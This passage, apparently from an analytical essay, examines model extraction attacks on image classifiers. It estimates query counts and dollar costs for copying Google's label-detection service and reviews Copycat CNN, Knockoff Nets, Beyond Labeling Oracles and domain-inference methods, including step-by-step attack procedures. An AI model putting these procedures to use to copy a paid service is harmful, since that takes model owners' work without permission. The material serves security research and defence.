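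Mathew acknowledges that this method can never guarantee a complete list, but infers from the shape of the curve that Nyckel found a large majority of the labels. The shape can't establish this. In the 1/rank^1.5 model with single-label answers, the first 200,000 queries find about 3,300 labels and the next 200,000 only about 1,350. The curve seems to be levelling off, yet 5,300 of the 10,000 labels are still missing. The numbers of labels seen on exactly one image and on exactly two would be better evidence, though Chao1 would use them to estimate only the minimum number of missing labels. Any such estimate also covers only labels that pictures in LAION-400M can trigger, so it would leave out any labels Google has for kinds of picture that people rarely put on the web.

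Mathew writes that the list includes "Chevrolet Corvair" but has no entry for "car", "sedan" or "pickup". This is odd because "car" was on one image in 19 in the GDELT data. If the label had still existed at anything like that frequency, 400,000 random web images would certainly have included it. Either Google removed or renamed the label after 2019, or Nyckel's list contains an error. Mathew uses the gap to argue that Google's labels wouldn't suit a used-car marketplace. This is also an argument for buying Nyckel's product, so an independent check would be useful.

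### Open Images as a clue

An attacker can start from a long list of labels that Google has published and that is closely connected to its service. The list comes from Open Images, a public dataset of about nine million photographs from Flickr. Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues chose its 19,794 classes from JFT, an internal Google dataset of more than 300 million images (*The Open Images Dataset V4*, 2018). The classes include animals, objects, scenes, events, materials and colours, a range similar to Firebase's examples for the cloud service.

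How the photographs were labeled is a stronger clue than this resemblance. A Google classifier trained on JFT scored the test and validation images for all 19,794 classes, and human annotators then checked every label that scored above 0.5. Kuznetsova and colleagues describe this classifier as an internal variant of one publicly available through Google Cloud Vision. So in 2018, the service's model and the Open Images classes came from the same source.

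The two lists may still differ. It is unclear from the description whether the public service returned all 19,794 classes or only some, and it may also have used JFT classes that Open Images left out. GDELT's count of 16,528 labels is consistent with the service returning most of the Open Images classes, but the two numbers could also be close by coincidence.

The dataset's list of labels has also grown. *Few-Shot Object Recognition from Machine-Labeled Web Images* (2016) counted 7,844 distinct labels in an early release. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) gives 19,957 classes, and *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) gives about 20,600 for version 7. This growth may not match changes in the cloud service.

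An attacker could check how well a public list of labels, such as that of Open Images, matches the service's own. If 900 of the first 1,000 labels that the service returned were in Open Images, the public list would probably cover most of the service's common labels. It might cover fewer of the rare ones, since few of those would appear in the first 1,000. It is harder to tell how much of the public list the service uses, because a label that it never returns may be absent from its list or just rare. But the public list still gives the attacker candidates to search for, and a directed search can reach rare classes much sooner than random sampling.

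Class frequencies in Open Images are also very uneven. About 300 classes account for the majority of the labels annotators checked, and under the 1/rank model the top 300 of 19,794 classes would account for 60%. This is only rough evidence for the model, because a majority could also mean 90%, and because Google deliberately had annotators check many rare labels in the training images.

### From seeing a label to learning it

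A label that appears once goes on the attacker's list, but the copy has only one example of it to learn from. Label coverage is the share of the target's labels that appear at least a stated number of times, so the same set of answers can give high or low coverage depending on that number. In the 1/rank model, 400,000 queries give 99.7% coverage if one appearance is enough, but only 4%, or about 410 of the 10,000 labels, if 100 are required.

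An attacker needs about 9.8 million random queries to collect an average of 100 examples of the rarest label, which makes up one answer in 98,000. Even with that many queries, the attacker would get fewer than 100 examples about half the time. The target of 100 is a round number, somewhat below the 130 or so images per class in the ImageNet attack, and some classes may need fewer. If label frequencies fall as 1/rank^1.5, the attacker needs about 259 million queries.

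A company can afford both tasks, at least in the milder model. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* still listed label detection at $1.50 per thousand images, with the first 1,000 a month free and a price of $1.00 per thousand above five million. Oracle, which also sells cloud image classification, uses a price of $0.25 per thousand in its example. Oracle's service has its own labels, so its column below only shows how much the list price affects the cost.

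| Task, with 10,000 labels and one label per answer | Queries | At Google's price | At Oracle's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| See all but about 1,400 labels (1/rank) | 100,000 | $149 | $25 |
| See all but about 30 labels (1/rank) | 400,000 | $599 | $100 |
| Collect 100 examples of the rarest label (1/rank) | 9.8 million | $12,300 | $2,450 |
| Collect 100 examples of the rarest label (1/rank^1.5) | 259 million | about $260,000 | about $65,000 |

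The Google column assumes that all the queries are made within one month. With eight labels per image, about 1.2 million queries are needed instead of 9.8 million, which would cost about $1,800 at Google's price. But by the time the rarest label in the 1/rank model has appeared 100 times, the most common one has appeared a million times, so most of the money is spent on more examples of labels that the copy could have learned much earlier.

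## Queries from inside and outside the problem domain

Random web photographs are suitable queries for a general tagging service because they should contain something it can label. Many target models are narrower, such as those that grade retinal scans or recognise traffic signs, and an attacker may have no pictures of either kind. Ordinary photographs can still produce a good copy of such a model, but they work much better against some targets than others, and the number of classes explains only part of the difference.

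### What counts as the problem domain

A query is in-domain if it belongs to the problem domain, meaning the kinds of input the owner built the target to classify. Any other query is out-of-domain.

The domain is broader than the training distribution, which describes how often each image appears in the data the owner collected. For example, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 are sets of animal and vehicle photographs that share nine of their ten classes. If a model learned those nine classes from CIFAR-10, the matching pictures in STL-10 are in its domain, although they come from a different distribution. The domain also differs from the list of labels. Two companies could sell classifiers for the same 200 bird species, one for photographs and one for old engravings, and the two classifiers would have different domains.

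The target $f$ assigns an answer to every image in $\mathcal{X}$, the set of all possible images. The problem domain is a subset $\mathcal{D}$ of $\mathcal{X}$, and the training distribution $P_V$ puts nearly all its probability on images inside $\mathcal{D}$. But an attacker can also collect $f$'s answers to images outside $\mathcal{D}$.

If someone sends a photograph of a bird to a traffic-sign classifier, the query is out-of-domain, but the classifier still returns a sign, perhaps "yield", because its softmax scores must add up to one. Although the label doesn't describe the bird, it is still a valid sample of the classifier's function $f$, and a copy can learn from it.

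Whether a cartoon bird is in-domain for a bird classifier depends on what the owner intended the model to do. If the owner built it for photographs, a cartoon of a cardinal is out-of-domain, even if "cardinal" is on the list and the model returns it. If the owner wanted it to handle drawings too, the cartoon is in-domain, even if the training data contained no drawings. An outsider may not know what the owner intended. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022), a paper on defences, avoids this problem by classifying attackers by the content of their queries. It calls them distribution-aware if their queries share semantic content with the training data, and knowledge-limited if they share none. An attacker who sent cartoon birds would probably count as distribution-aware, because the training data also shows birds.

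Almost every photograph is in-domain for a general tagging service, so the distinction no longer helps the attacker choose between photographs. A street scene and a close-up of a rare orchid are both in-domain, but the orchid is much more likely to produce a label that the attacker hasn't collected yet. Only unusual inputs such as random noise are clearly out-of-domain.

### How Copycat works

Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018), in *Copycat CNN*, asked whether an attacker could copy a deep network with photographs that have nothing to do with its task. They believed they were the first to try this. A journal version, by Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2021), in *Copycat CNN*, dropped some of the original assumptions and tested more tasks. In that version the attack has five steps:

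1. The attacker collects a large number of ordinary photographs. In the experiments these were 3,088,392 images from ImageNet and COCO, without their original labels.
2. The attacker sends them to the target and keeps only the hard label for each one.
3. Some labels come back far more often than others, so the attacker evens them out by deleting random images from the common classes and duplicating images in the rare ones.
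4. The attacker trains a copy on the photographs and the target's labels. The 2018 paper recommends starting from a pretrained network and replacing its last layer with one that has an output for each of the target's classes.
5. If the attacker also has some in-domain images, the target labels those too, and the copy gets a second, shorter round of training on them. This is fine-tuning, and it is optional.

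The fourth step assumes that the attacker knows how many classes there are, or that the first three steps have revealed all of them.

Copycat can work because a classifier divides all of $\mathcal{X}$, not just its problem domain, into one region per class. If enough unrelated photographs fall near the boundaries that also separate the in-domain images, a copy that classifies them as the target does will have boundaries in roughly the same places. To check this, Correia-Silva and colleagues plotted the target's internal representation of both kinds of image for digit and facial-expression recognition. The random photographs were more spread out, but they lay next to training images of the same class. The plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had already picked out neighbouring random photographs of the same class for each training image, so the copies' accuracy is a better test.

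### Results on seven tasks

For each of seven tasks, Correia-Silva and colleagues trained a target and then three copies with the same architecture. They trained one copy only on in-domain images, one only on random photographs, and one on random photographs before fine-tuning it. All three used the target's hard labels. The accuracy figures are averages over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The last three columns give each copy's accuracy as a share of the target's.

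| Task | Classes | Target's accuracy | In-domain images only | Random photographs only | Random, then in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions | 101 | 69.2% | 58.3% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Traffic signs | 30 | 97.9% | 84.2% | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 99.6% | 94.5% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| House numbers | 10 | 92.4% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Objects | 9 | 95.2% | 94.4% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
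| Facial expressions | 7 | 88.7% | 93.8% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Pedestrians | 2 | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Because these are shares, the 96.7% for human actions corresponds to an actual accuracy of about 67%. They also don't measure fidelity.

The results are often quoted in terms of the F1 score, which combines two quantities for each class. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are right, and recall is the share of the class's images that get the label:

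$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the doctoral thesis *Copycat CNN*, Correia da Silva (2023), the method's lead researcher, reports that every copy, including one of a commercial service, reached more than 96.4% of its target's F1 score.

The attacker had about three million random photographs but only about 101,000 in-domain images of human actions and 55,000 of digits. Attackers may well face this choice between a lot of unrelated data and a little related data, but because the amounts differ so much, we can't conclude from the table that unrelated photographs are more useful per query than in-domain ones.

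Some of the random photographs were probably not out-of-domain either. The object task uses nine of CIFAR-10's classes, including dogs, birds and ships, which are also common in ImageNet. Correia da Silva later had to remove 266 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to get a version without CIFAR-10's content. The pool must also have contained some recognisable human actions, since everyday photographs show people doing things. The digit task is a cleaner test, because few photographs in ImageNet or COCO look like a single handwritten digit. On that task, the copy came within half a percentage point of the target.

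For most tasks, the copy's accuracy stopped improving at about 100,000 query photographs. For human actions, the task with by far the most classes, it stopped at about a million. Architecture also mattered more for this task. When Correia-Silva and colleagues used AlexNet, an older and weaker network, for the copies, the one for human actions reached only 78.0% of the target's accuracy. Much of this loss comes from the architecture rather than the attack, since an AlexNet trained on the original data also did much worse than the target.

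They also copied a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure Emotion API, which recognised facial expressions. The copy reached 90.3% of the service's accuracy with a million random photographs, 96.2% with 1.5 million and 96.4% with three million. At the prices of the time, the first million queries cost about $1,000. The 2018 paper had reported at least 97.3% for the same service. So the attack worked on a commercial service without access to its training data. But the test used only seven expressions, and the attacker knew what they were, so the result is weak evidence about services with thousands of labels.

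### Classes that random photographs rarely trigger

Copycat needs the target classifier to assign some of the query images to every class, and Correia-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that random photographs may not achieve this. If the classifier assigns one photograph in ten million to a class, three million random queries have about a 74% chance of missing that class. If it assigns no photograph in the pool to the class, more queries from that pool won't help.

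Photographs triggered every class in all seven tasks. When Correia-Silva and colleagues instead queried the targets with three million images of random pixels, some classes never came up, and the labels were too uneven to balance. This test used about as many queries as before, so the failure must come from the lack of variety in the images. A classifier presumably responds in much the same way to different images of random noise.

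The thesis lists the number of answers for each class in a smaller run with 500,000 photographs per task. The counts were very uneven, even for tasks with few classes. One of the seven facial expressions accounted for 404,910 answers, or 81% of the total, while another had 1,406. Among the 101 human actions, the most common label appeared 80,143 times and the rarest 72 times. An even split would have given each label about 4,950. Of the 101 labels, 99 appeared at least 100 times and 75 at least 1,000 times.

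Correia da Silva correctly observes that the classes with the most answers do not have the highest F1 scores, and that classes that are easy for the target tend to be easy for the copy. One class had 10,179 answers, but the copy's F1 score for it was only 0.05 because the target scored only 0.24. Another class had 663 answers, and the copy scored 0.91 on it, compared with 0.89 for the target.

However, this doesn't mean that the number of answers is unimportant. The right comparison is between the copy and the target on the same classes, and grouping the thesis's per-class scores that way gives a clear pattern:

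| Answers per class | Number of classes | Target's average F1 | Copy's average F1 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 400 | 6 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 400 to 999 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 90% |
| 1,000 or more | 75 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 92% |

The copy did noticeably worse only on the rarest classes. For the class with 72 answers, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.55. There were only six classes, and performance on one of them was very poor to begin with. Still, a drop on rare classes is expected, because duplicating 72 photographs to match the size of the other classes gives the copy no new information about where the boundary lies.

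Over all 101 classes, the copy in this run kept about 90% of the target's average F1 score, well below the thesis's headline figure of 96.4%. The most likely reason is that this run used fewer queries, although it also used different software from the 2021 experiments.

Fine-tuning did little to fix the problem, raising the copy's average F1 score from about 0.60 to 0.61. The class with 72 answers gained another 728 from the in-domain images, but its score rose only from 0.55 to 0.57. The in-domain images also had gaps. One action came up as an answer to only 15 of them, compared with 1,258 of the random photographs.

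### Knockoff Nets with random queries

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz studied a similar attack in *Knockoff Nets*, but their attacker gets more information from each query because the target returns full scores. The attacker doesn't know the target's training data, its architecture or what its classes mean. The random version of the attack is the one-pass extraction loop, with images drawn at random from a large pool and a copy that starts from a pretrained network. The paper also tests an adaptive version, which learns from the target's answers which images to send next.

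An attacker of this kind can copy a model without knowing any class names, because the length of the score vector gives the number of classes, K, and the copy can have K unnamed outputs. To work out what an output stands for, the attacker can look at the images that score highest on it. A general tagging service, by contrast, names the labels it returns but doesn't reveal how many others there are.

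The choice of pool determines how much the attacker needs to know beforehand. According to the summary by Correia-Silva and colleagues, Orekondy and colleagues used three kinds. The first was the target's own training images, without their labels. The second, the closed-world pool, mixed the training images of all their targets with ImageNet and Open Images. The third, the open-world pool, contained only images from the two public collections. A closed-world attacker avoids the worst form of the missing-class problem because the pool contains examples of every class. Only the open-world results are relevant to an attacker who doesn't know what the target classifies.

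Orekondy and colleagues also claim that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service could cost as little as $30, far less than the $1,000 that Copycat needed for Azure's expressions. The two figures don't conflict, because the services were priced differently, their answers may have contained different amounts of information, and "reasonable" is a lower standard than 90% of the target's accuracy.

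### An independent reproduction

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) repeated the attack on three of the original targets and added two new ones. The targets classify Caltech-256 (a broad set of everyday objects and animals), CUBS (photographs of bird species), retinal scans by severity of diabetic eye disease, German traffic signs, and CIFAR-10. Every target and every copy was a ResNet-34, a common image network, trained from pretrained weights. The attacker sent 100,000 images from ImageNet, 100 per class, and received the target's scores for all of its own classes.

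| Target | Classes | Labels also in ImageNet | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 256 | 42% | 74.6% | 72.2% | 97% |
| CUBS birds | 200 | 1% | 77.2% | 70.9% | 92% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | none | 98.1% | 94.8% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | none | 94.6% | 88.2% | 93% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 5 | none | 71.1% | 53.5% | 75% |

The results for Caltech and the birds are close to those of Orekondy and colleagues, where accuracy fell from 78.8% for the target to 75.4% for the copy on Caltech, and from 76.5% to 68.0% on the birds. The retina results differ more. Orekondy and colleagues had a weaker target, at 58.1%, and their copy reached 47.7%, which is 82% of the target's accuracy, compared with 75% for Atli and colleagues. Atli and colleagues attribute the difference to the two targets labelling the queries differently.

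The number of classes alone doesn't predict whether copying will fail. The target with the most classes was one of the two easiest to copy, and the one with the fewest was the hardest. The gap between these two is larger than it appears in the last column, because random guessing is right 20% of the time with five classes but only about 0.4% of the time with 256.

### Overlap between the queries and the task

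A natural explanation is that ImageNet covers some targets' classes better than others. It contains 42% of Caltech's labels, 1% of the bird labels and none of the retina labels, and the copies get worse in the same order. A result in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) fits this explanation. Extra ImageNet queries helped attackers with little prior knowledge most, especially against the Caltech classifier and a classifier of indoor scenes. The paper argues more generally that such attacks depend on what the attacker already knows.

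The traffic signs don't fit this pattern, because they also have no labels in common with ImageNet, yet their copy kept as much of the target's accuracy as Caltech's did. This is unlikely to be a fluke, because Copycat's traffic-sign copy also matched its target, using different sign images and only hard labels. So a copy can do very well without shared labels, though they may still help.

Shared labels are also a crude measure of overlap. CIFAR-10 gets a zero in the table because its classes have broad names such as "dog", while ImageNet's are mostly more specific. But the content of CIFAR-10 overlaps with 266 of ImageNet's classes. The problem is milder for the birds, since a photograph of a different species is still a photograph of a bird. Atli and colleagues acknowledge that ImageNet contains classes from the same families as CIFAR-10 and CUBS. Their filter for out-of-domain queries,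 which judged the images themselves, worked well for every target except Caltech. If we compared content instead of names, the retina scans and the traffic signs would probably be the only two tasks with almost no overlap, and these have the worst and one of the best results in the table.

The variety of the queries matters as well. In another experiment, Atli and colleagues used the retina scans as queries against the other four targets, and the copies reached between 3.9% and 41.9% accuracy. Neither ImageNet nor the retina scans share any labels with the traffic signs, so shared labels can't explain the difference between the two pools on that target. ImageNet's thousand classes of photographs contain far more shapes, colours and textures than the retina scans. Variety may also explain why the retina target was hard to copy. Grading eye disease probably depends on small details that hardly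 vary across ordinary photographs, whereas traffic signs differ in bold shapes and colours that do. These experiments didn't test that explanation directly.

The attack may have succeeded partly because all five targets had started from pretrained weights. When Atli and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch for two of the tasks and attacked those, the copies were much less accurate. The copy of the traffic-sign target had an accuracy of 54.5%, compared with 91.5% for the target, and the copy of the CIFAR-10 target had 61.4%, compared with 84.5%. It made little difference whether the copy was a ResNet-34 or a different pretrained network, so a mismatch between those two architectures is not the main problem. A more likely reason is that pretrained networks respond to similar features, and ordinary photographs vary in those features. If so, the traffic-sign result in the table depends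 a good deal on the owner's decision to start from pretrained weights.

### Where the number of classes does matter

The copies in the table learned from full scores. In a separate comparison with somewhat weaker copies, Atli and colleagues found that when the target returned only the top label, accuracy fell from 68.5% to 41.9% for Caltech and from 54.8% to 18.0% for the birds, but only from 92.4% to 91.6% for the traffic signs. They attribute the losses to the number of classes, because a single label leaves out more information when there are 200 possible answers than when there are five.

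This is plausible, but CIFAR-10 is an exception. It has only ten classes, yet its copy's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 53.6%, while the copy of the traffic sign classifier, which has 43 classes, lost less than a point. The uneven distribution of answers may partly explain the drop. In the CIFAR-10 attack with full scores, the copy was weakest on horses and deer, two classes that the ImageNet queries had rarely triggered. Its accuracy was 79% on horses, compared with the target's 96%, and 95% on cars, compared with 97%.

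Copycat's results suggest that the number of queries matters too. Copycat also used hard labels, and its copy kept 96.7% of the target's accuracy with 101 classes, but it sent about 30,000 queries per class, compared with about 390 for Caltech and 500 for the birds. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison, but they are consistent with the view that hard labels and a long class list mainly increase the number of queries needed to make a copy, rather than prevent it.

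An attacker copying a general tagging service doesn't have to worry about a mismatch like the one between ImageNet and retina scans, since the service is meant for ordinary photographs. *D-ADD* (2025), a more recent paper on a defence, still describes Knockoff Nets as a strong attack provided the queries resemble the training data, as they would here. But three million queries spread over 10,000 labels average 300 per label, a hundredth of what Copycat had for human actions, and the rare labels would get far fewer. A tagging service also doesn't have to assign every picture to one of K classes. It can return an empty list when no label scores above its cut-off, and the attacker then loses the forced answers that made unrelated photographs useful.

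Atli and colleagues expected the attack to weaken against services such as Google's, which they described as returning at most 20 of more than 10,000 labels, but they didn't test this. Their largest target had 256 classes, and Copycat's largest had 101. Ullah and Khojasteh's 2026 experiments include the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, but with in-domain queries. None of these experiments tested a target with thousands of classes.

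## Whether a model can be copied without knowing its domain

Ordinary photographs were enough to copy a traffic-sign classifier, though probably few of them looked like traffic signs. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran et al., posted 2023, journal version 2024) gives reasons to doubt that this works in general. It argues that published attacks succeed because the attacker can already sample from the target's data distribution, even when this assumption is unstated. Attackers without such data need many more queries, and getting the data is already much of the work of training a model without the target.

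### The argument and a small example

The argument has three premises:

1. The copy only has to match the target on inputs from the problem domain.
2. The target's behaviour outside the domain need not determine its behaviour inside it.
3. The attacker can't tell which inputs lie inside the domain.

The attacker must therefore either know something about the domain beforehand or send so many queries that enough fall within it by chance. If a share $q$ of the queries is in-domain, collecting $n$ in-domain answers takes $n/q$ queries on average. For example, if one query in a thousand is in-domain, collecting 10,000 in-domain answers takes an average of 10 million queries.

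The paper illustrates this with linear classifiers that have one, five and nine parameters, for which it counts two, six and ten points. A simple case on a line gives the same counts. Suppose the inputs are numbers, the problem domain runs from 0 to 1, and the target labels inputs below 0.9 "cat" and those above it "dog". The threshold is the only parameter, and the attacker needs at least two points, one on each side, to see both labels. If the target also switches labels at four places outside the domain, the five thresholds divide the line into six stretches, and an attacker who doesn't know the domain needs a point in each. With nine thresholds, the attacker needs ten points.

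These are minimums, because an attacker can see that the answer changes between two points without knowing exactly where. The attacker can narrow down the threshold by repeatedly testing the midpoint between them. Ten such tests shrink a gap of length 1 to less than 0.001. An attacker who knows the domain therefore needs 12 queries, while one who has to locate all nine thresholds needs about 100, if every gap starts at about the same length. The extra queries improve the copy only outside the domain, where nobody will use it.

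Queries outside the domain also can't replace queries inside it here. Suppose the domain runs from 0 to 1 and the true threshold is 0.9. If the attacker has tested only −0.1 and 1.1, and got "cat" and "dog", the threshold could be anywhere in between. Guessing 0.5 would mislabel everything from 0.5 to 0.9, which is 40% of inputs if they are evenly spread across the domain.

But this assumes that the target can switch its answer anywhere. Suppose the target is a logistic regression that returns its score, $p = 1/(1+e^{-(wx+\beta)})$. If its scores at $x = 10$ and $x = 12$ correspond to logits of 4 and 5, then $w = 0.5$ and $\beta = -1$, so the threshold is at exactly $x = 2$, far from both queries. The second premise is therefore false for logistic regression. Neural networks are much more flexible, but they don't behave arbitrarily outside their domain either, so the premise needs to be tested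 experimentally.

### What the experiments add

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* altered its target models so that their answers to out-of-domain queries revealed less about the task. This shows what an owner could build, but is weaker evidence about the models owners normally train. The alteration also made the targets somewhat less accurate, so a copy of an altered target could be worse partly because the target itself was less accurate.

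The paper's estimate of how often random queries land in the domain also needs some caution, because it depends partly on the choice of softmax temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax turns them into scores. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give a top score of 0.87 at temperature 1, but only 0.51 at temperature 4.

The main empirical finding, from *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, is that having in-domain data at the start affects the result more than the attacker's rule for choosing queries does.

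### The target as a labelling service

If the attacker has to collect in-domain images anyway, the target's main contribution is to label them. This explains the paper's title, since computer scientists use "oracle" for something that answers questions on demand. Let $c_x$ be the cost of collecting an image, $c_y$ the cost of labelling it by hand, and $c_q$ the price of a query. Training a model from scratch on $N$ images costs $N(c_x + c_y)$ in data, and copying costs $N(c_x + c_q)$, so the attacker saves

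$$N(c_y - c_q).$$

Suppose someone needs 100,000 images, each of which costs 5 cents to collect, 3 cents to label by hand and 0.15 cents to send to the target. Collecting and labelling them costs $8,000 by hand and $5,150 using the target, a modest saving for a copy that will probably inherit some of the target's mistakes. But if a specialist charges $5 to grade each image, as might happen with retinal scans, the cost by hand rises to $505,000 while the cost using the target stays the same. Even if the target supplies only labels, it can therefore save a copier most of the cost of the data.

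The target's answers can also be more useful for training than human labels, although the comparison treats the two as equivalent. In the ImageNet attack by Jagielski and colleagues, a copy trained on the target's answers slightly outperformed the same network trained on human labels.

### Does the copy only have to work inside the domain?

The first premise suits a thief who wants a working product better than an attacker doing reconnaissance. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes fidelity extraction as matching the target even on adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes. Such inputs can lie just outside the distribution the owner had in mind, so an attacker who wants to study them can use some answers that a thief would consider wasted. The attacker's task is still no easier, because someone who wants to fool a traffic-sign classifier needs to know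 how it treats traffic signs.

### How much do unrelated images reveal?

Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, tested something close to the second premise with a single photograph. They cut a busy city scene into patches and rotated, sheared and recoloured them. They fed mixtures of these patches to a target network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and trained a copy on the target's scores. Although the photograph contained almost none of the classes, the copy reached 69.0% accuracy on real ImageNet images, against 69.5% for the target.

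The copy started from random weights, so shared pretraining can't explain this result, though it may have helped when Atli and colleagues copied their targets with ImageNet queries. The patches also didn't closely resemble the test images. In a plot of the copy's internal representation for the smaller CIFAR-10 task, the patches clustered in the centre and the real images lay around them. The copy therefore had to extrapolate from the patches to the real images, whereas Copycat's random photographs had in-domain images near them.

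The choice of photograph made a large difference. After 30 passes through the patches, a copy trained on the city scene reached 52.2% accuracy on ImageNet, while one trained on a picture of a bridge reached 40.0%. A copy trained on random noise stayed at 0.1%, no better than guessing. Asano and Saeed found that denser pictures generally worked better, which fits the earlier evidence that queries need variety.

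The attack also took a very large number of queries, since the target had to score newly mixed patches throughout. The best copy was at 46.1% after ten passes and needed 200 to reach 69.0%. The attacker used these queries to make up for the lack of in-domain images, which is one of the two options the argument leaves open.

The result was worse when *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) tested a medical-image classifier with queries from a distant domain. The copies reached only 37.06% with full scores and 40.15% with hard labels. The survey concludes that such attacks can recover meaningful behaviour, but whether 40% is meaningful depends on what guessing would achieve. Full scores should be more informative than labels alone, so their failure to help suggests that the losing classes' scores were mostly noise on images this far from the task.

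The second premise can hold, but ordinary networks reveal more than it implies. Networks that recognise everyday objects seem to rely on shapes and textures that also occur in unrelated photographs. A medical classifier may depend on details that rarely occur elsewhere, and the premise is much closer to the truth for such a classifier.

### Can the attacker find the domain?

The third premise often fails on the first query. Someone who sends a picture of a bird to a classifier and gets "yield" back can guess that it recognises traffic signs, then find plenty of pictures of them on the web. To prevent this, the owner could replace the class names with numbers, though customers would then need a key to interpret them.

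Gu and Chen (2023), in *Adaptive Domain Inference Attack*, studied an attacker who sees only numbered classes and their scores. The attacker arranges a collection of images as a tree, with datasets as branches and their classes as leaves, and draws a batch of images by choosing branches and leaves at random. For each image, the attacker measures how evenly the target spreads its scores $p_1, \dots, p_K$ over the K classes:

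$$\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log \frac{1}{p_k}$$

The normalised entropy is 0 if one class gets the whole score and 1 if all classes get the same score. If it is 0.83 or less, the attacker treats the image as one that the target recognises and becomes more likely to draw from the same leaf and branch. Otherwise, the attacker becomes less likely to draw from them. The cut-off is lenient. With ten classes, an image passes if the top class gets 0.45 and the other nine share the rest equally.

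In five tests, the search settled after about 40 rounds of 1,000 queries. Gu and Chen put this at about a hundredth of what their previous method needed. That method, from *GAN-Based Domain Inference Attack* (Gu and Chen, 2023), trains an image generator on each candidate dataset and ranks the datasets by how little the target disturbs the training. The newer search doesn't need a whole matching dataset. Each target had ten classes from a mixture of seven datasets. Gu and Chen removed those classes from the attacker's collection, leaving only related ones, such as other handwritten digits.

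The images were small and grey, however, and the search fails if the collection covers none of the target's classes. A classifier can also be confident about an image from outside its domain, so low entropy suggests but doesn't prove that an image belongs to that domain. Gu and Chen used the images they found to reconstruct training data, so we don't know how good a copy those images would have produced. Gu, He and Chen (2025) later published a peer-reviewed version of the method in *Adaptive Domain Inference Attack with Concept Hierarchy*.

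An attacker may not need to find the domain if a public collection already contains images from it. If 1% of a collection is in-domain, 100,000 random queries include about 1,000 in-domain images, and the copy can learn from them even if the attacker doesn't know which ones they are.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* can reasonably count a public collection such as ImageNet as prior knowledge. It argues that studies credit the attack with finding information that the attacker's data already contained, and some of the literature supports this. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) reports that early attacks chose in-domain queries, and that some assumed access to the target's own training set. But anyone can download ImageNet, so counting it as prior knowledge does not protect a model's owner. The argument is more reassuring for an owner whose domain is missing from public collections,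 such as a manufacturer with photographs of its own defects.

Few people seem to have raised objections of this kind in response to *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, and Shafran and the other authors don't seem to have replied to any publicly. The Hebrew University's undated record of the paper shows one citation in the Scopus database. That count may be out of date or miss preprints such as *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), which cites the paper, but it suggests that there has been little direct debate. The underlying problem has had more attention. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) has a separate category for attacks that use data from outside the problem domain, and describes the gap between the two domains as their main difficulty.

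### A service that accepts almost any photograph

The third premise matters much less for a general tagging service, because almost any photograph is in-domain. But it still matters for individual labels. The pictures that should trigger a rare label form a tiny domain, and an attacker who has never seen the label doesn't know what that domain contains. The formula $n/q$ then applies to each label separately, which is why rare classes take so many random queries to copy.

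Asano and Saeed's copy learned classes that it had never seen. Its output for pandas, for example, responded to much the same patterns as that of a normally trained network. But the target had returned a panda score for every patch of the city street scene, however low the score. A service that returns only ten labels would almost never include that score, so the copy would learn very little about pandas from the street scene.

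Asano and Saeed also tested targets that return less information. On CIFAR-100, the copy's accuracy fell from 68.7% with full scores to 64.7% with the top five and 60.8% with hard labels. On ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes, hard labels reduced it from 69.0% to 43.8%. The top five labels cover 5% of CIFAR-100's list, while a service that returns ten labels from a list of 10,000 covers 0.1%. Nobody seems to have tested copying with output that incomplete, but I expect the second premise to hold much better for rare labels on such a service than it did for ImageNet's classes with full scores.

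A label's name is also prior knowledge, because the attacker can use it to search for pictures. The attacker can do this for every label from the start if the class list is published, but otherwise only for labels that the model has already returned or that seem worth guessing.

The labelling-service claim probably describes this attacker well, but it should not reassure the owner. Photographs are nearly free on the web, while choosing among 10,000 labels by hand is so slow that even the Open Images annotators checked a classifier's suggestions instead. Most of the cost of the dataset is therefore in the labels. But Open Images has already published many of them, so an attacker would save the most by using the model for labels that public datasets lack or cover thinly.

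## Choosing the next query from the answers so far

Most random queries return labels that the copy has already learned. An attacker can do better by using the answers so far to choose which images to send next. Most published rules for choosing them score each candidate image with a formula that usually sums over the target's classes. When a service hides its class list, a rule's usefulness therefore depends on how missing classes affect that sum.

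### Learning which groups of images to sample

The adaptive version of Knockoff Nets needs a pool of images that already have labels of their own, such as ImageNet. These labels don't have to match the target's. Orekondy and colleagues arrange them in a tree with similar classes under a common parent. To choose an image, the attacker starts at the root, picks a branch at random at each fork, and draws from the group at the end. Each branch $z$ has a number $H(z)$, and the attacker picks it over its siblings with probability

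$$\pi(z) = \frac{e^{H(z)}}{\sum_{z'} e^{H(z')}}.$$

The attacker converts the target's answer into a reward $r$, compares it with the recent average $\bar r$, and updates the chosen branch:

$$H(z) \leftarrow H(z) + \alpha\,(r-\bar r)\,(1-\pi(z)).$$

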